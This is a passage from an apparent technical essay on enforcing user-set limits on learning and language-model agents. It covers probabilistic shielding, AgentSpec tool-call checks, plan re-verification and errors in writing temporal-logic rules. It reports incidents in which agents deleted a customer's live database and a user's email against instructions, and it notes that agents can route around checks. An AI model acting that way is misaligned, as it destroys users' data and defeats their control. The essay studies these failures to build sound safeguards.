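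Someone also has to supply the shield's model of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues call this the main downside of their method and argue that it is unavoidable whenever the safe actions depend on the state of the environment. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) describes a shield that infers the model from observations while the agent runs. This saves a lot of work, but the shield then depends on learning, which it was meant to avoid, and is only as reliable as the model it infers.

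### When no action is completely safe

If every action carries a small risk, a rule that requires zero risk forbids every action. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) instead lets the designer choose a limit p on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. In McMahan's terms, this limit is a chance limit with a budget of zero.

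Their method first calculates β(s), the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s that any policy can achieve. It is 1 if s is itself unsafe, and otherwise

β(s) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · β(s′)

Value iteration can approximate β, but stopping it early makes every state look safer than it is. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use variants that give an upper bound on β.

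The shield then adds an allowance q to each state, for the risk the agent may still take, starting at p. Whenever the agent chooses an action, it also chooses an allowance q′(s′) for each state that could come next, under two conditions:

Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q′(s′) ≤ q and q′(s′) ≥ β(s′)

The first condition prevents the agent from allocating more risk than it has available. The second prevents it from committing to more safety in any state than is achievable there.

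Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant is allowed a 5% risk of ending up at noon. It is considering a delay that has an 80% chance of leading to a state where it can avoid all risk, and a 20% chance of leading to a state where the risk is at least 10%. The delay carries a risk of at least 2% (20% × 10%), so the shield permits it, but would block it if the starting allowance were 1%. The assistant can decide how to divide the remaining 3% between the two states. If it assigns the full 5% to the risky state, its allowance there is 25%, because 20% × 25% is 5%, and it must then avoid all risk in the other state.

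Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that bases its choices only on the current state and allowance stays within the limit p, however badly it performs otherwise, so the limit holds while the agent is still learning. They also prove that if β is exact, the best policy under the shield achieves as much reward as the best policy that respects the limit. If β is an upper bound, the reward approaches that optimum as the bound gets tighter, provided that some policy is strictly safer than the limit requires.

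These results assume that the designer knows the probabilities of all transitions that matter for safety, whereas for the water-tank shield the designer needed to know only what was possible. If the designer estimates a 3% risk as 1%, the guarantee can fail. The assumption is easier to defend for a robot on a grid than for a user whose habits the agent is still learning. If the designer has to estimate the probabilities by experiment, violations can happen during the experiments.

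The allowance also makes the problem larger, which can slow down learning. In tests on grid worlds, a data buffer and a Pac-Man game, the shielded agent stayed within its limit in every case. It earned more reward than two standard methods that learn to respect a limit during training. It usually learned a little more slowly than an agent with no safety limit, and much more slowly on a bridge over lava, where the unrestricted agent took the direct, dangerous route.

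### Instructions and checks for language-model agents

Many current assistants are built around a large language model, which reads a description of the situation and chooses the next tool to call, such as one that sends an email or deletes a file. The easiest way to give such an agent a rule is to write it in plain language, in the prompt or in a file of standing instructions that the agent reads as its memory. The model usually follows the rule, but the rule is only one part of a long text that influences its choice, and nothing in the mechanism prevents the model from choosing a forbidden action. The rule is therefore not a hard constraint. It isn't strictly a soft constraint either, because no one has specified a penalty for breaking it.

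In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had told it to change nothing without his permission. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would keep development databases separate from live ones. That separation protects live data whether or not the agent follows its instructions.

An instruction can also get lost. In February 2026 a user of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, told it to check with her before acting on her mailbox, but it began deleting her email. By her account, the mailbox was so large that the agent condensed its record of the conversation to make room, and her instruction disappeared. The agent had followed the same instruction on a small test mailbox.

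These two cases don't show how often agents disregard instructions, but they do show that an explicit instruction is not a guarantee.

The alternative is to have ordinary code check every tool call before it runs. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for such checks. Each rule has a triggering event, conditions to check and a response. In the paper's introductory example, a user asks her agent to transfer $100 to Bob. She means her son, but she may know several people called Bob.

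```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Before any transfer, the code checks whether the recipient is a family member, and if not, the user must confirm the payment. A rule with several conditions takes effect only when all of them are true. The transfer rule isn't part of the conversation, so it can't get lost in a long one.

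A rule can trigger one of four responses: ending the task, asking the user, carrying out an action fixed in advance, or telling the language model to reconsider. Telling the model to reconsider leaves the decision to the model, so it is a poor choice for a limit that must always hold. Asking the user leaves the decision to her, and in Yan's experiment people approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that their own "ask" rules referred to them.

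Wang and colleagues tested their rules on three kinds of agent. The first was a coding agent that received 750 risky requests, such as to post sensitive files online. It tried to run a program for 422 of them, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs, or 79%. In two categories, which account for 58 of the 422, the programs did not contain the flaw that the request was meant to produce. Without those categories, the share is 91%, which fits the claim that the rules caught over 90%. For one type of security weakness, though, the rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs.

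Wang and colleagues then acted as the user and inspected the 333 flagged programs. They judged 58 harmless and let them run, so about one flag in six was a false alarm.

The second agent controlled a simulated household robot, and the benchmark included both hazardous and safe tasks:

| Type of task | Completed without rules | Completed with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fire hazard | 28.57% | 0% |
| Property damage | 68.75% | 0% |
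| Breaking or dropping things | 78.57% | 0% |
| Safe tasks | 58.62% | 54.26% |

With the rules in place, the robot completed no hazardous tasks in any of the ten categories tested. It also failed at about one in thirteen of the safe tasks it would have completed without them. The third agent, which drove a simulated car, obeyed traffic law in all eight scenarios with six rules in place.

The checks took between one and three milliseconds, while runs averaged about 25 seconds for the coding agent and 10 for the robot. The main delay comes from waiting for a user to respond.

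These are strong results for hazards that Wang and colleagues had in mind when they wrote the rules. They based the rules on descriptions of the same types of risk that the tests contained, and they set aside most of the risky cases for testing. The results therefore show that a rule can cover new instances of a known danger, but they provide little evidence about dangers that no one has described.

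### Actions and their meaning

The main objection to outside enforcement is that a checker has access to an agent's actions but not to their meaning. A program can easily compare a meeting time with 12:00, but enforcing "don't send anything that would embarrass me" is much harder, and that rule may matter more to the user.

Even simple rules can allow harmful actions and block harmless ones. A check for the standard delete command will miss a program that empties a file instead of deleting it, and it will stop the agent from removing an unneeded temporary file. To catch programs that spread content from untrusted websites, Wang and colleagues flag any program that both contacts an address outside an approved list and writes output. This check would flag a program that contacts an unapproved site but prints only the time. They admit that tracing the data through the program would be more accurate.

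An agent may also reach a forbidden result through actions that are all permitted. If a rule prevents the calendar tool from moving a meeting to noon, the agent can still email a colleague to suggest noon, and the colleague may then move the meeting. This can happen even when the agent isn't trying to get around the rule, since sending an email is a natural next step after the calendar tool blocks the change.

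Having a language model write the checks helps only partly. Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 to do this, and its rules caught 87% of the risky code and prevented five of the eight traffic violations. Their robot results are hard to interpret because they report two figures for the share of risky cases caught, 95.56% and 70.96%, and also give 95.56% as the precision, the share of flagged cases that were risky. One rule missed the danger of heating a kettle because the kettle contained wine. Another, meant to prevent harmful spills, banned all pouring, which stopped the robot from watering a houseplant.

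Supporters of outside enforcement can reply that much of this depends on where the check is placed and what it does when it is unsure. KAoS lets administrators enforce a rule at the resource it protects as well as at the agent. If the user's calendar refuses all noon meetings, it will refuse a request from her agent and one from a colleague who has received the agent's email. Because the calendar checks the resulting meeting, the user doesn't have to anticipate every way it could be requested.

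A checker can also treat anything it doesn't recognise as forbidden. The rule that protected laptops from water listed the things that may get wet, such as houseplants, and stopped the robot from pouring onto anything else. If the list is incomplete, some plants go without water, but no laptop is damaged as long as the robot identifies objects correctly. A user who calls a limit inviolable will often accept unnecessary refusals in exchange for fewer missed violations.

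For limits that depend on meaning, a second language model could judge each action. It would catch violations that a fixed check would miss, and it could keep the user's rule in its own short prompt, separate from the long conversation in which the OpenClaw user's instruction disappeared. But it would also be a learned system that can misjudge a case, so it can make violations rarer without ruling them out. A user who wants a rule that is never broken still has to express it in terms that ordinary code can check, such as a recipient, an amount, a time or a file.

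## Whether a guarantee survives learning and error

A checker outside the agent has to test every action while the agent runs. Another approach is to check the agent's whole plan before the agent starts, and again whenever learning changes the plan. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2011; first published in 2000) develops this approach for agents that learn while they work, in reply to Weld and Etzioni's call to arms.

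### Checking a plan again after each change

Gordon's plans are finite-state machines. A plan has a fixed number of states with arrows between them, and each arrow lists the actions that take the agent along it. In her example, two rovers and a lander explore a planet. The first rover collects samples and hands them to the second, which delivers them to the lander. The lander transmits data to Earth. Two of the rules are that the second rover must never deliver while the lander is transmitting, and that once the first rover has delivered something, the lander must eventually receive something.

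A program called a model checker searches everything the plan could lead to and either confirms a rule or produces a counterexample. If a learned change fails the check, the agent can go back to the old plan and try a different change, or it can repair the new plan. Gordon works out only the first remedy and leaves methods of repair to later research.

Checking takes time, so she first asks which changes can't break a rule.

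| Change to a single agent's plan | Preserves prohibitions | Preserves "eventually" rules |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an arrow, or some of the actions on it | Yes | Yes |
| Move actions to another existing arrow from the same state | Yes | Not always |
| Make the agent stay in its current state instead of moving on | Yes | Not always |
| Move actions to a new arrow that leads to another state | Not always | Not always |
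| Add an arrow, or allow more actions on one | Not always | Not always |

Removing something from a plan leaves a smaller set of possible action sequences, so if all the old sequences obeyed the rule, the remaining ones do too. Even removing an arrow between a delivery and the lander's response can't break the second rule, because the old plan had no sequence that avoided the response and a removal can't create one. A removal can leave the plan with no way to continue, so Gordon adds that the learner must make sure the plan still allows some action.

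Moving actions between existing arrows doesn't make any new action possible, so it can't break a prohibition. But it can create a loop in which the agent never reaches the required response.

When several agents learn separately, only removing behavior is sure to be safe. For example, the lander may learn to keep transmitting where it used to move on. This change breaks no prohibition by itself, but it can let the three machines reach a combination of states that they could not reach before.

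For all other changes, Gordon limits the new check to what the change could affect. The search starts from the altered state and first follows only the altered action. If learning has just added an action to an existing arrow in a single plan, the check for a prohibition only tests whether that action is forbidden.

She timed these methods on three simulated agents with up to 45 states each, or 91,125 combined states. After a random change, checking a prohibition took about half a millisecond instead of 0.21 seconds, a 400-fold speed-up. For "eventually" rules, the checking time fell by only about half. Her largest speed-up, half a billion-fold, came from a quick test for added actions under "eventually" rules, which took 6 microseconds where the full check took 48 minutes. This figure overstates the quick test's advantage, because the full check found every violation, over 12,000 on average,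 while the quick test gave a single verdict. In the larger plans, half of its verdicts were false alarms. A false alarm makes the agent give up a useful change but never breaks a rule, and the agent can try many other changes in the time it saves.

Gordon's method doesn't cover deadlines or plans that involve chance. It can check that an agent will eventually ask its user, but not that the agent will ask within five minutes.

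### What can happen and how likely it is

In Electric Elves, learning changes the estimated probabilities, and the planner uses them to compute a new policy under the same rules. Each new policy therefore comes with its own check, but the check's reliability depends on the estimates.

Constraint propagation uses very little of what the agent estimates. For each state s and action a, it needs only the set of next states with an estimated probability above zero. Call this set Model(s, a), and let World(s, a) be the set of states that can really come next. If a policy passes the check, it will break no prohibition in the real world as long as

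World(s, a) ⊆ Model(s, a) for every state s and action a

The reason is the same as for Gordon's removals. The planner has then considered every course of events that can really happen, and none of them contained a violation. The model can be wrong about everything else. If the agent believes its user answers 60% of its questions and she really answers 20%, its policy may be poor, but it will still keep her rules. A model that includes too many possibilities is also safe, though it makes the agent refuse more.

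This is an advantage over penalties, since a change in one probability made the agent with a penalty of 50 start risking noon meetings. The tradeoff is that someone has to make sure the model leaves nothing out.

The model that Scerri and colleagues published assumes that users answer questions correctly, so if a user asks for fifteen more minutes, the model treats her arrival at the new time as certain. In practice, people who ask for fifteen minutes sometimes take thirty. In the noon example, the user might ask at 11:30 for a delay to 11:45 and still be missing at 11:45, yet the planner would assign asking zero risk of reaching noon. The assumption is usually close enough for estimating utilities, but it is enough to make a guarantee of probability zero false.

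### Zeros in the estimates

An agent could also learn from experience which transitions are possible. The simplest estimate of a transition's probability is its frequency, the number of times it happened divided by the number of times it could have. A transition the agent has never observed then gets a probability of zero.

Suppose one delayed meeting in a hundred really slips to noon. The chance that the agent has never seen this happen after n delays is 0.99ⁿ:

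| Delays observed | Chance of having seen no slip |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 50 | 61% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 300 | 5% |

After 50 delays, the agent will more likely than not consider a slip impossible. It will delay meetings freely and report that it can't break the rule, although each delay carries a 1% risk of breaking it. The rule restrains the agent only after the first violation, which rules out delays permanently because the count of slips never returns to zero.

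Statisticians often avoid zeros by smoothing, for example by adding one imaginary observation of every outcome:

P(s′ | s, a) = (times s′ followed + 1) / (n + K)

where n is the number of real observations and K the number of possible next states. With the 2,800 states of the meeting MDP and 50 observations, a state that the agent has never seen gets a probability of 1/2,850, or about 0.035%. That may be a sensible estimate for calculating utility, but it ruins constraint propagation. Noon becomes a possible result of every action in every state, so the first round of updates marks everything as forbidden.

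Oddly, the agent may then behave as if there were no rule, because F is true for every action and so no longer affects the choice. (In the two-phase version, it discards every action in the first phase and has nothing left to choose from.)

The better solution is to keep the list of possible transitions separate from the estimates of how often they happen. A programmer can specify that the clock never goes backwards, that a delay moves a meeting by at most an hour and that a user can't be in two places at once. The agent then learns probabilities only for the transitions on the list. The model behind the water-tank shield is such a list. A person can check the list, but she still has to anticipate cases such as a user who asks for fifteen minutes and takes thirty.

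### Staying within a limit while learning

Other methods try to keep an agent within its limits when part of the model is missing. In *AlwaysSafe* (2021), by Thiago Simão, Nils Jansen and Matthijs Spaan, the programmer supplies a reduced model that contains only the features relevant to safety. The agent uses this model to stay within its limit while it learns the rest from experience. For the lunch rule, the reduced model would describe how meeting times can change but not how much colleagues mind waiting. The limit applies to expected cost, so even with a perfect reduced model it would protect the user only on average.

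The probabilistic shield that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues published in 2025 gives a stronger guarantee, but it requires correct probabilities for everything that affects safety. An agent without a model can instead raise a penalty whenever it exceeds its limit, but it then complies only in the long run, after exceeding the limit many times.

An agent can also test each proposed change against data. The Michael Dukakis Institute, a Boston think tank, reported on a framework of this type from researchers at the University of Massachusetts and Stanford, who call the algorithms Seldonian after Asimov's character Hari Seldon. A user could tell an insulin pump's software to improve its dosing without making dangerously low blood sugar more frequent. The algorithm adopts a change only if the data support enough confidence that the limit will hold. Otherwise, it reports that it has found no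 solution.

This resembles Gordon's check after each change, but with statistical confidence in place of proof. Reaching that confidence takes a lot of data. If n independent trials produce no violation, we can be 95% confident only that the true violation rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a change breaks a rule less than once in a thousand trials therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a violation. At the hundred or so meetings a month that Electric Elves handled, this would take two and a half years, and the meetings would all have to be similar.

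### When every action carries some risk

When no action is certain to follow the user's rules, the Electric Elves algorithm does not account for how likely each action is to break them. For example, if a rule forbids meetings at noon, the algorithm may immediately move a meeting to noon even when asking the user would carry only a slight risk of breaking the rule.

Under the obvious correction, utility would hardly ever count. The agent would choose the action with the lowest estimated probability of a violation and use utility only to break ties, but these probabilities are hardly ever exactly equal. If asking has a risk of 0.0010 and a value of 6.5, while cancelling the meeting has a risk of 0.0009 and a value of −20, the agent cancels, giving up 26.5 points to reduce the risk by one in ten thousand.

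The correction also makes the agent's choice depend on how likely violations are, not just whether they are possible. If the agent's estimate of the risk of asking falls from 0.0010 to 0.0008, it asks instead of cancelling. So the protection against changes in learned probabilities lasts only while at least one action is free of risk.

A limit on risk gives utility a larger role. The agent might choose the most valuable action with a risk of at most 5%, and the least risky action only if none qualifies. But an action's risk depends on what the agent does afterwards, so a planner can end up switching between policies forever. Suppose, as an invented example, that each postponement has a 4% chance of leading to noon and otherwise leaves the agent where it was, while asking carries no risk but is worth less. If the current policy is to ask, postponing once and then asking has a risk of only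 4%, so the planner changes the policy to postponing. Under that policy the agent postpones repeatedly and the risk approaches 100%, so the planner changes the policy back to asking, and the cycle repeats.

Czarnecki and co-authors propose learning algorithms for problems with such limits. They look for a single deterministic policy that, in every state, earns as much reward as possible while keeping the probability of reaching forbidden states within the same limit. They describe this as a significant challenge that nobody had yet met. The allowance in probabilistic shielding also avoids the circularity. With an allowance of 5%, the first postponement uses 4 percentage points and leaves about 1, so the shield blocks the second postponement.

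### Absolute prohibitions and small risks

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), raise the same difficulty for a moral theory that absolutely forbids killing an innocent person. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A bystander can stop him only by shooting him, and doesn't know whether the skier intends to kill them or is innocent. If the smallest chance of innocence makes shooting wrong, the theory will forbid it in practically every real case, because nobody can rule out innocence.

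The theory could instead permit shooting when the chance of innocence is below some threshold. Jackson and Smith then add a second skier, who threatens ten other people. The chance that each skier is innocent is just below the threshold, so the theory permits shooting each of them. But the chance that at least one is innocent is above the threshold, so the theory forbids shooting both.

An agent that applies a risk threshold to each action separately also has this problem. Under a 5% threshold, it may delay one meeting despite a 4% risk of moving it to noon, then delay another with the same risk. Together, the two delays have a risk of about 7.8%, which a 5% threshold for the pair would forbid.

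Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in 2008 that risks to different people should not be added up, because each skier has his own claim not to be shot. If it is permissible to shoot each of them, it is permissible to shoot both. This reply might suit an agent whose rules protect many people, such as a rule against revealing any colleague's medical appointments. It doesn't help a user whose lunch hour is exposed to hundreds of small risks, since all of them fall on her.

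For her, the limit should apply to the agent's whole policy, as it does in probabilistic shielding. The first delay may then use up so much of the allowed risk that too little is left for the second. This makes sense when both delays threaten the same person's lunch, though it would be strange if shooting one skier became wrong because of an unrelated skier on another slope. She also has to decide what period the limit covers. A limit of 5% a day allows about one violation a month, and the chance of having none in 250 working days could be as low as three in a million.

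### Errors about where the user is

Even with a perfect list of transitions, the agent has to know which state it is in. Friday judged whether its user was in her office partly by her computer activity. Suppose she has forbidden it to act alone when she is in her office at the time of a meeting, and she is at her desk reading a printed paper. Because her computer is idle, Friday records her as being elsewhere, doesn't apply the rule, and delays the meeting without asking. The proof covers only whether Friday's policy is correct for the state it has recorded, and here it is.

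Scerri and colleagues call the user's location a heuristic for when she is likely to arrive. Occasional errors matter little for this use, because the agent is only estimating how late she will be. But a rule that depends on her location needs it to be right every time. If the sensors miss her one time in twenty, the rule fails to protect her at those times, however well the agent has learned her habits.

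Friday could apply the rule whenever she might be in her office, but it can seldom rule that out, so it would ask nearly every time. She can choose between these errors by how she writes the rule. For example, she could forbid Friday to act alone unless it has recorded her as outside the building, so that it must ask when it has no record of where she is. Friday would then ask more often and wrongly act alone less often, though it could still record her as outside if she left her handheld in a taxi.

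Requirements have a similar weakness. A rule that Friday must ask her is satisfied once Friday sends the question, even if she never sees it. Scerri and colleagues point out that an agent that hands over a decision by email may not know whether the user has read the message.

### Other people's agents

The lunch rule avoids sensing errors, because Friday can read a meeting's time in the calendar. But other people can change the calendar. Each Friday followed its own user's rules, so if one user had forbidden noon meetings and her colleague had not, the colleague's Friday could delay their shared meeting until noon.

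The published model doesn't allow for this, because the team's expected meeting time changes only when the agent itself reschedules. The model gives a delay by another agent zero probability, although for most users about half of the monitored meetings were delayed or cancelled. Adding these delays would correct the error, but if the model allowed any colleague to move any meeting to noon at any time, every state before the meeting would become forbidden, as with smoothing. The programmer would have to work out which moves are realistic. For instance, if other Fridays delay meetings only in short steps, then only late-morning meetings are at risk.

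When someone else does move a meeting to noon, the formula for F causes another problem. F is true for every action in a forbidden state, so it no longer separates the actions that the user's other rules prohibit from those they allow. Suppose she has also forbidden Friday to act alone while she is in her office. Once the meeting is at noon, the published ordering lets Friday ignore that rule too, even though it could easily obey it. Replacing F with a list of the prohibitions at risk would prevent this but require more storage. Weld and Etzioni's planner doesn't have this problem, because it tests each action against each constraint separately and counts only new violations.

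Gordon's method could in principle check all the agents' plans together, but the number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten Fridays with 2,800 states each would have about 3 × 10³⁴ combined states. She mentions a model checker that handled a system with 10¹²⁰ states by using techniques that reduce the search, but many such techniques suit only certain systems and few are fully automatic. The users would also have to share their agents' plans with the machine doing the checking, and those plans could reveal a lot about their habits.

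A user can avoid most of these difficulties by forbidding her agent's actions instead of their results. To obey "never move a meeting to noon yourself", Friday only has to compare the new time with 12:00 before it acts. As long as it always has some permitted action, such as asking her, its ability to follow the rule doesn't depend on learned probabilities, a complete list of transitions or what other agents do. But the rule doesn't stop a colleague from moving the meeting to noon, which would also make her miss the nursery pickup.

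## Whether users can write the rules they mean

A rule against moving meetings to noon protects a user differently from a rule against noon meetings, and she may not notice that she is choosing between them. Proofs and shields guarantee only that the agent follows the rule she entered. If that rule leaves out a case she cares about, the agent can follow it and still do what she wanted to prevent.

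### Menus in Electric Elves

Scerri and colleagues built a rule-entry tool in which a user chose values for features and actions instead of writing probabilities or rewards. For a meeting, the features included its original start time, how far away its current start time was, the user's location and her response to any question. These choices are enough for her to write a rule about one moment in one meeting, such as "ask me if I'm in my office when it starts", without knowing how likely anything is.

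Friday's users could not write some other reasonable rules. Friday planned each meeting with a separate MDP, so no state described two meetings, and a user could not forbid it to move more than two of her meetings in a day. The features that Scerri and colleagues name for meetings don't identify the other attendees. Their framework allows more features, but a user who wanted to protect only her meetings with the director would have needed a designer to add one. She would also have needed a new feature for a rule that allows noon meetings on days when her partner collects the child.

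Even rules that fit the vocabulary could fail to do what the user meant. Read literally, the lunchtime rule meeting-time = 12 PM lets Friday move a meeting to 12:15. It also lets an hour-long meeting start at 11:45 and take up most of the lunch hour. A user could fix the first problem by forbidding every start time from 12:00 to 1:00, but fixing the second also requires a feature for the meeting's length.

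The rule action ≠ "ask" also forbids waiting, which is a less obvious problem. Once Friday has asked, the rule, read literally, requires it to ask again at the next step instead of waiting for the answer. The user can prevent this by limiting the rule to states in which Friday still controls the decision, but she has to think of doing so. The example that Scerri and colleagues show on the tool's screen is also a double negative. It forbids Friday from *not* transferring control, and they add in the caption that this forces a transfer.

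### Instructions and limits in smart homes

Much of the research on whether ordinary people can write rules concerns smart homes. Many smart homes use trigger-action programming, in which a user writes rules such as "IF it begins to rain THEN close the window". The results for simple rules are encouraging. In a study by Ur and colleagues, cited in *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy* (Huang and Cakmak, 2015), people correctly created the rules they were given about 80% of the time.

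Predicting what a set of rules will do is harder. A trigger can be an event, such as the start of rain, or a state, such as the fact that it is raining, and people confuse the two. *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (Brackenbury, Deora and colleagues, 2019) identified ten kinds of mistake involving timing, the order of actions and false expectations. The study showed 153 people prewritten rules, half of which contained one of these mistakes. Most kinds of mistake made it harder for participants to predict what a rule would do, so people who make them may have trouble noticing them.

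A trigger-action rule specifies what to do, whereas a hard constraint specifies what must never happen. *AutoTap* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2019) compares these two ways of expressing a wish. Its example is a user who wants the window closed whenever it rains. A rule that closes the window when rain starts isn't enough, because someone may open the window during a storm. She also needs the rule "IF the window opens WHILE it is raining THEN close the window". Alternatively, she can state that the window should never be open while it is raining, and the AutoTap system will write both rules for her.

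Zhang and colleagues first asked 71 owners of smart devices for ten statements each about what their homes should always or never do. Nearly all the statements fitted one of seven templates, such as "[state] should never be active while [state]". Half of the participants saw four examples before answering, and most of their statements included a condition, such as nobody being at home. Only about 29% were unconditional, like "My thermostat should never go above 75 degrees", compared with about 65% among participants who saw no examples. The difference suggests that people leave out conditions unless prompted, which would make their rules broader than they intend. However, the examples may just have encouraged more elaborate answers, and the survey asked for statements that hold at all times.

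In a second study, 78 people each tried to express seven wishes, drawn at random from a set of fourteen. One group wrote trigger-action rules and the other filled in AutoTap's templates. The template group did better on all fourteen wishes, and the difference was statistically significant for five. The difference was largest where a single limit required several rules. For instance, fewer than 5% of the rule group wrote both rules needed to stop a robot vacuum cleaner from getting stuck on the drawstring of the open curtains, while over 55% of the template group got the limit right. Zhang and colleagues based the tasks on wishes from their first study, so the set probably favours templates.

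This result supports the approach of Weld and Etzioni and of Electric Elves, in which the user states a limit and a planner finds actions that stay within it. But many people who used the templates still got the vacuum task wrong. A common mistake was stating that an open curtain and a running vacuum cleaner "should always occur together", which starts the vacuum cleaner whenever someone opens the curtain. In another task, which needed either two templates or six rules, everyone in both groups missed some cases.

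Participants' opinions of the two interfaces did not indicate which one produced better rules. They gave the trigger-action interface an average usability score of 70.4 and the templates 63.2, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

McCall, Zeng and colleagues tested templates of this kind with a much larger group of 447 smart-home users in *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming* (2023). Over 90% of participants wrote a suitable rule in some scenarios and nobody did in others, a difference that an average would hide. A tool can work well for a rule about a thermostat but fail for one about a door, and the user has no way to tell whether it works for the rule she is writing.

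A "never" rule can also allow brief violations. AutoTap models everything the devices could do, finds the steps that would break the user's statement and writes rules that react to those steps. It can't stop a person from opening a window in the rain, so it closes the window afterwards, and it counts the statement as satisfied if violations are only momentary. This is fine for a window, but an agent can't take back a forbidden email a second after sending it, so the user needs a check before the email is sent.

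### Mistakes in temporal logic

AutoTap translates each template into linear temporal logic, the language that Alshiekh and colleagues used for the water tank's rules. Experts can skip the templates and write the logic directly, so it matters how well they understand it. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the research in *Little Tricky Logic* after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing the logic in a talk on robot planning. Neither he nor the audience, who had some knowledge of the logic, noticed.

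They gave three kinds of task to students on an applied logic course and to researchers who had used the logic before:

| Task | 57 students, 2021 | 29 researchers, 2021 | 11 students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% wrong | 28% wrong | 47% wrong |
| Explain a formula in English | 23% wrong | 15% wrong | 24% wrong |
| Judge whether a sequence of events satisfies a formula | 12% showed a misunderstanding | 3% | 14% |

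(The percentages in the last row are calculated from the published counts of misunderstandings.)

Writing was the hardest task, and it is the one users face when they create a rule. Judging a particular sequence was the easiest, but the comparison makes it look easier than it is, because a guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time. The questions also varied in difficulty between tasks.

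The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". In temporal logic, a formula without a temporal operator applies only to the first moment. A user who never wants Friday to delay the meeting needs G ¬delay, where G means "always". If she writes just ¬delay, her rule forbids a delay only at the first step. In English, "don't delay the meeting" doesn't need an "always", so the word is easy to forget.

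Students also had trouble with "until". In the logic, "x until y" requires y to happen eventually, and about half of the 57 students overlooked this when they explained formulas in English. Others wrote always(Red) until (not Red) for a light that stays on and then goes off. This formula requires that, at every moment before the light goes off, it will stay on forever. Only a light that is off from the start satisfies it, because there is then no earlier moment to check. Greenman and colleagues overlook this case when they call the formula impossible to satisfy.

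Training reduces these mistakes but doesn't eliminate them. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, again found mistakes among experts. It includes a version of the logic for sequences that end. Most users will never write a formula, but choosing between words such as "always", "never" and "only when" in a menu raises the same difficulties.

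### One request, three rules

Suppose a user tells Friday, "Don't delay my three o'clock without me." In the formulas below, *delay* means that Friday delays the meeting, *open* means that it has asked her about a delay and she hasn't answered, and *yes* means that she agrees to one. The expression p W q means that p holds until q happens, or forever if q never happens. Her request could become any of these rules:

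- **Never:** G ¬delay
- **Not while a question is open:** G(open → ¬delay)
- **Not until she agrees:** ¬delay W yes

They give different verdicts on the same behaviour:

| What Friday does | Never | Not while | Not until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delays the meeting at 2:50 without asking | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Asks at 2:55 and delays at 3:00 with no answer | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
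| Asks at 2:55, gets a yes at 2:58 and delays at 3:00 | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Does the same, then delays again at 3:15 without asking | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |

She probably wants to allow only the third sequence, and none of the rules does that. "Never" blocks even a delay she has agreed to. "Not while" lets Friday delay the meeting before asking her, and also after she says no, because the question is then closed. "Not until" stops constraining Friday after her first yes.

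The rule she means requires a new yes for every delay:

(¬delay W yes) ∧ G(delay → X(¬delay W yes))

The second half repeats the condition after each delay and requires the "always" that students often left out. Few users would write this formula, and few who read it would see that it differs from the third rule only in the fourth sequence.

The usual "until" of temporal logic would add another problem. It requires the user to say yes eventually, so Friday would break the rule whenever the user refused a delay or didn't reply. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) describes a further misreading, in which the first condition has to end when the second begins. In one of the paper's examples, a child can't have cookies until the homework is done. Under this misreading, the child must get a cookie as soon as the homework is finished. Friday would likewise have to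 delay the meeting as soon as the user agreed.

In Electric Elves, the user could forbid delays in every state where her recorded response is anything other than yes. Whether this rule prevents the second delay depends on whether Friday clears her response after the first, which she can't learn from a menu that lists the feature as "user response".

### Rules drafted by a language model

A language model can translate a user's request into a rule that ordinary code can check, so she reviews a rule instead of building one from menus or writing a formula. This should help, because participants in the study by Greenman and colleagues made about half as many errors explaining formulas as writing them. But trained students still misread nearly a quarter of the formulas, and someone without training would presumably do worse.

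The model could explain the rule in plain English, but the explanation can hide the mistake. If the user asks for no delay until she agrees, and the model writes the third rule above, an accurate explanation is that Friday won't delay the meeting until she agrees. She will accept this because it repeats her own words, but it also repeats their ambiguity, and the rule still allows the second delay at 3:15.

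The rules that o1 wrote for Wang and colleagues could be too narrow or too broad, as the kettle and houseplant examples showed. Their tests measured how well the rules caught known hazards, not whether the rules matched a particular user's wishes or whether she would have noticed a mismatch.

Very simple settings avoid logical errors but can't express much. The three-way menu in Yan's experiment left little room for error, yet it brought outcomes no closer to people's stated preferences than a language model did. This may be partly because a single setting for all spending can't distinguish $12 of travel insurance from a $25 lounge pass. More detailed settings would let users make that distinction, but would also give them more ways to make mistakes.

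### Catching mistakes before they matter

These findings are a reason not to treat a user's first draft as final. They are a weaker reason to stop her from writing rules at all, because software can find some mistakes and help her find others.

Conflicts between statements are the easiest problems to find. Zhang and colleagues gave AutoTap seven scenarios in which several statements affected the same devices. It wrote rules that satisfied all the statements where this was possible. Where it wasn't, AutoTap correctly reported the conflict but didn't resolve it. For example, one window was supposed to be always open but never open while the air conditioner was on. These scenarios tested only the software, and users also have to understand its reports. *My IoT Puzzle*, which describes another smart-home tool, reports that feedback and explanations helped people identify and correct conflicts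 between their rules.

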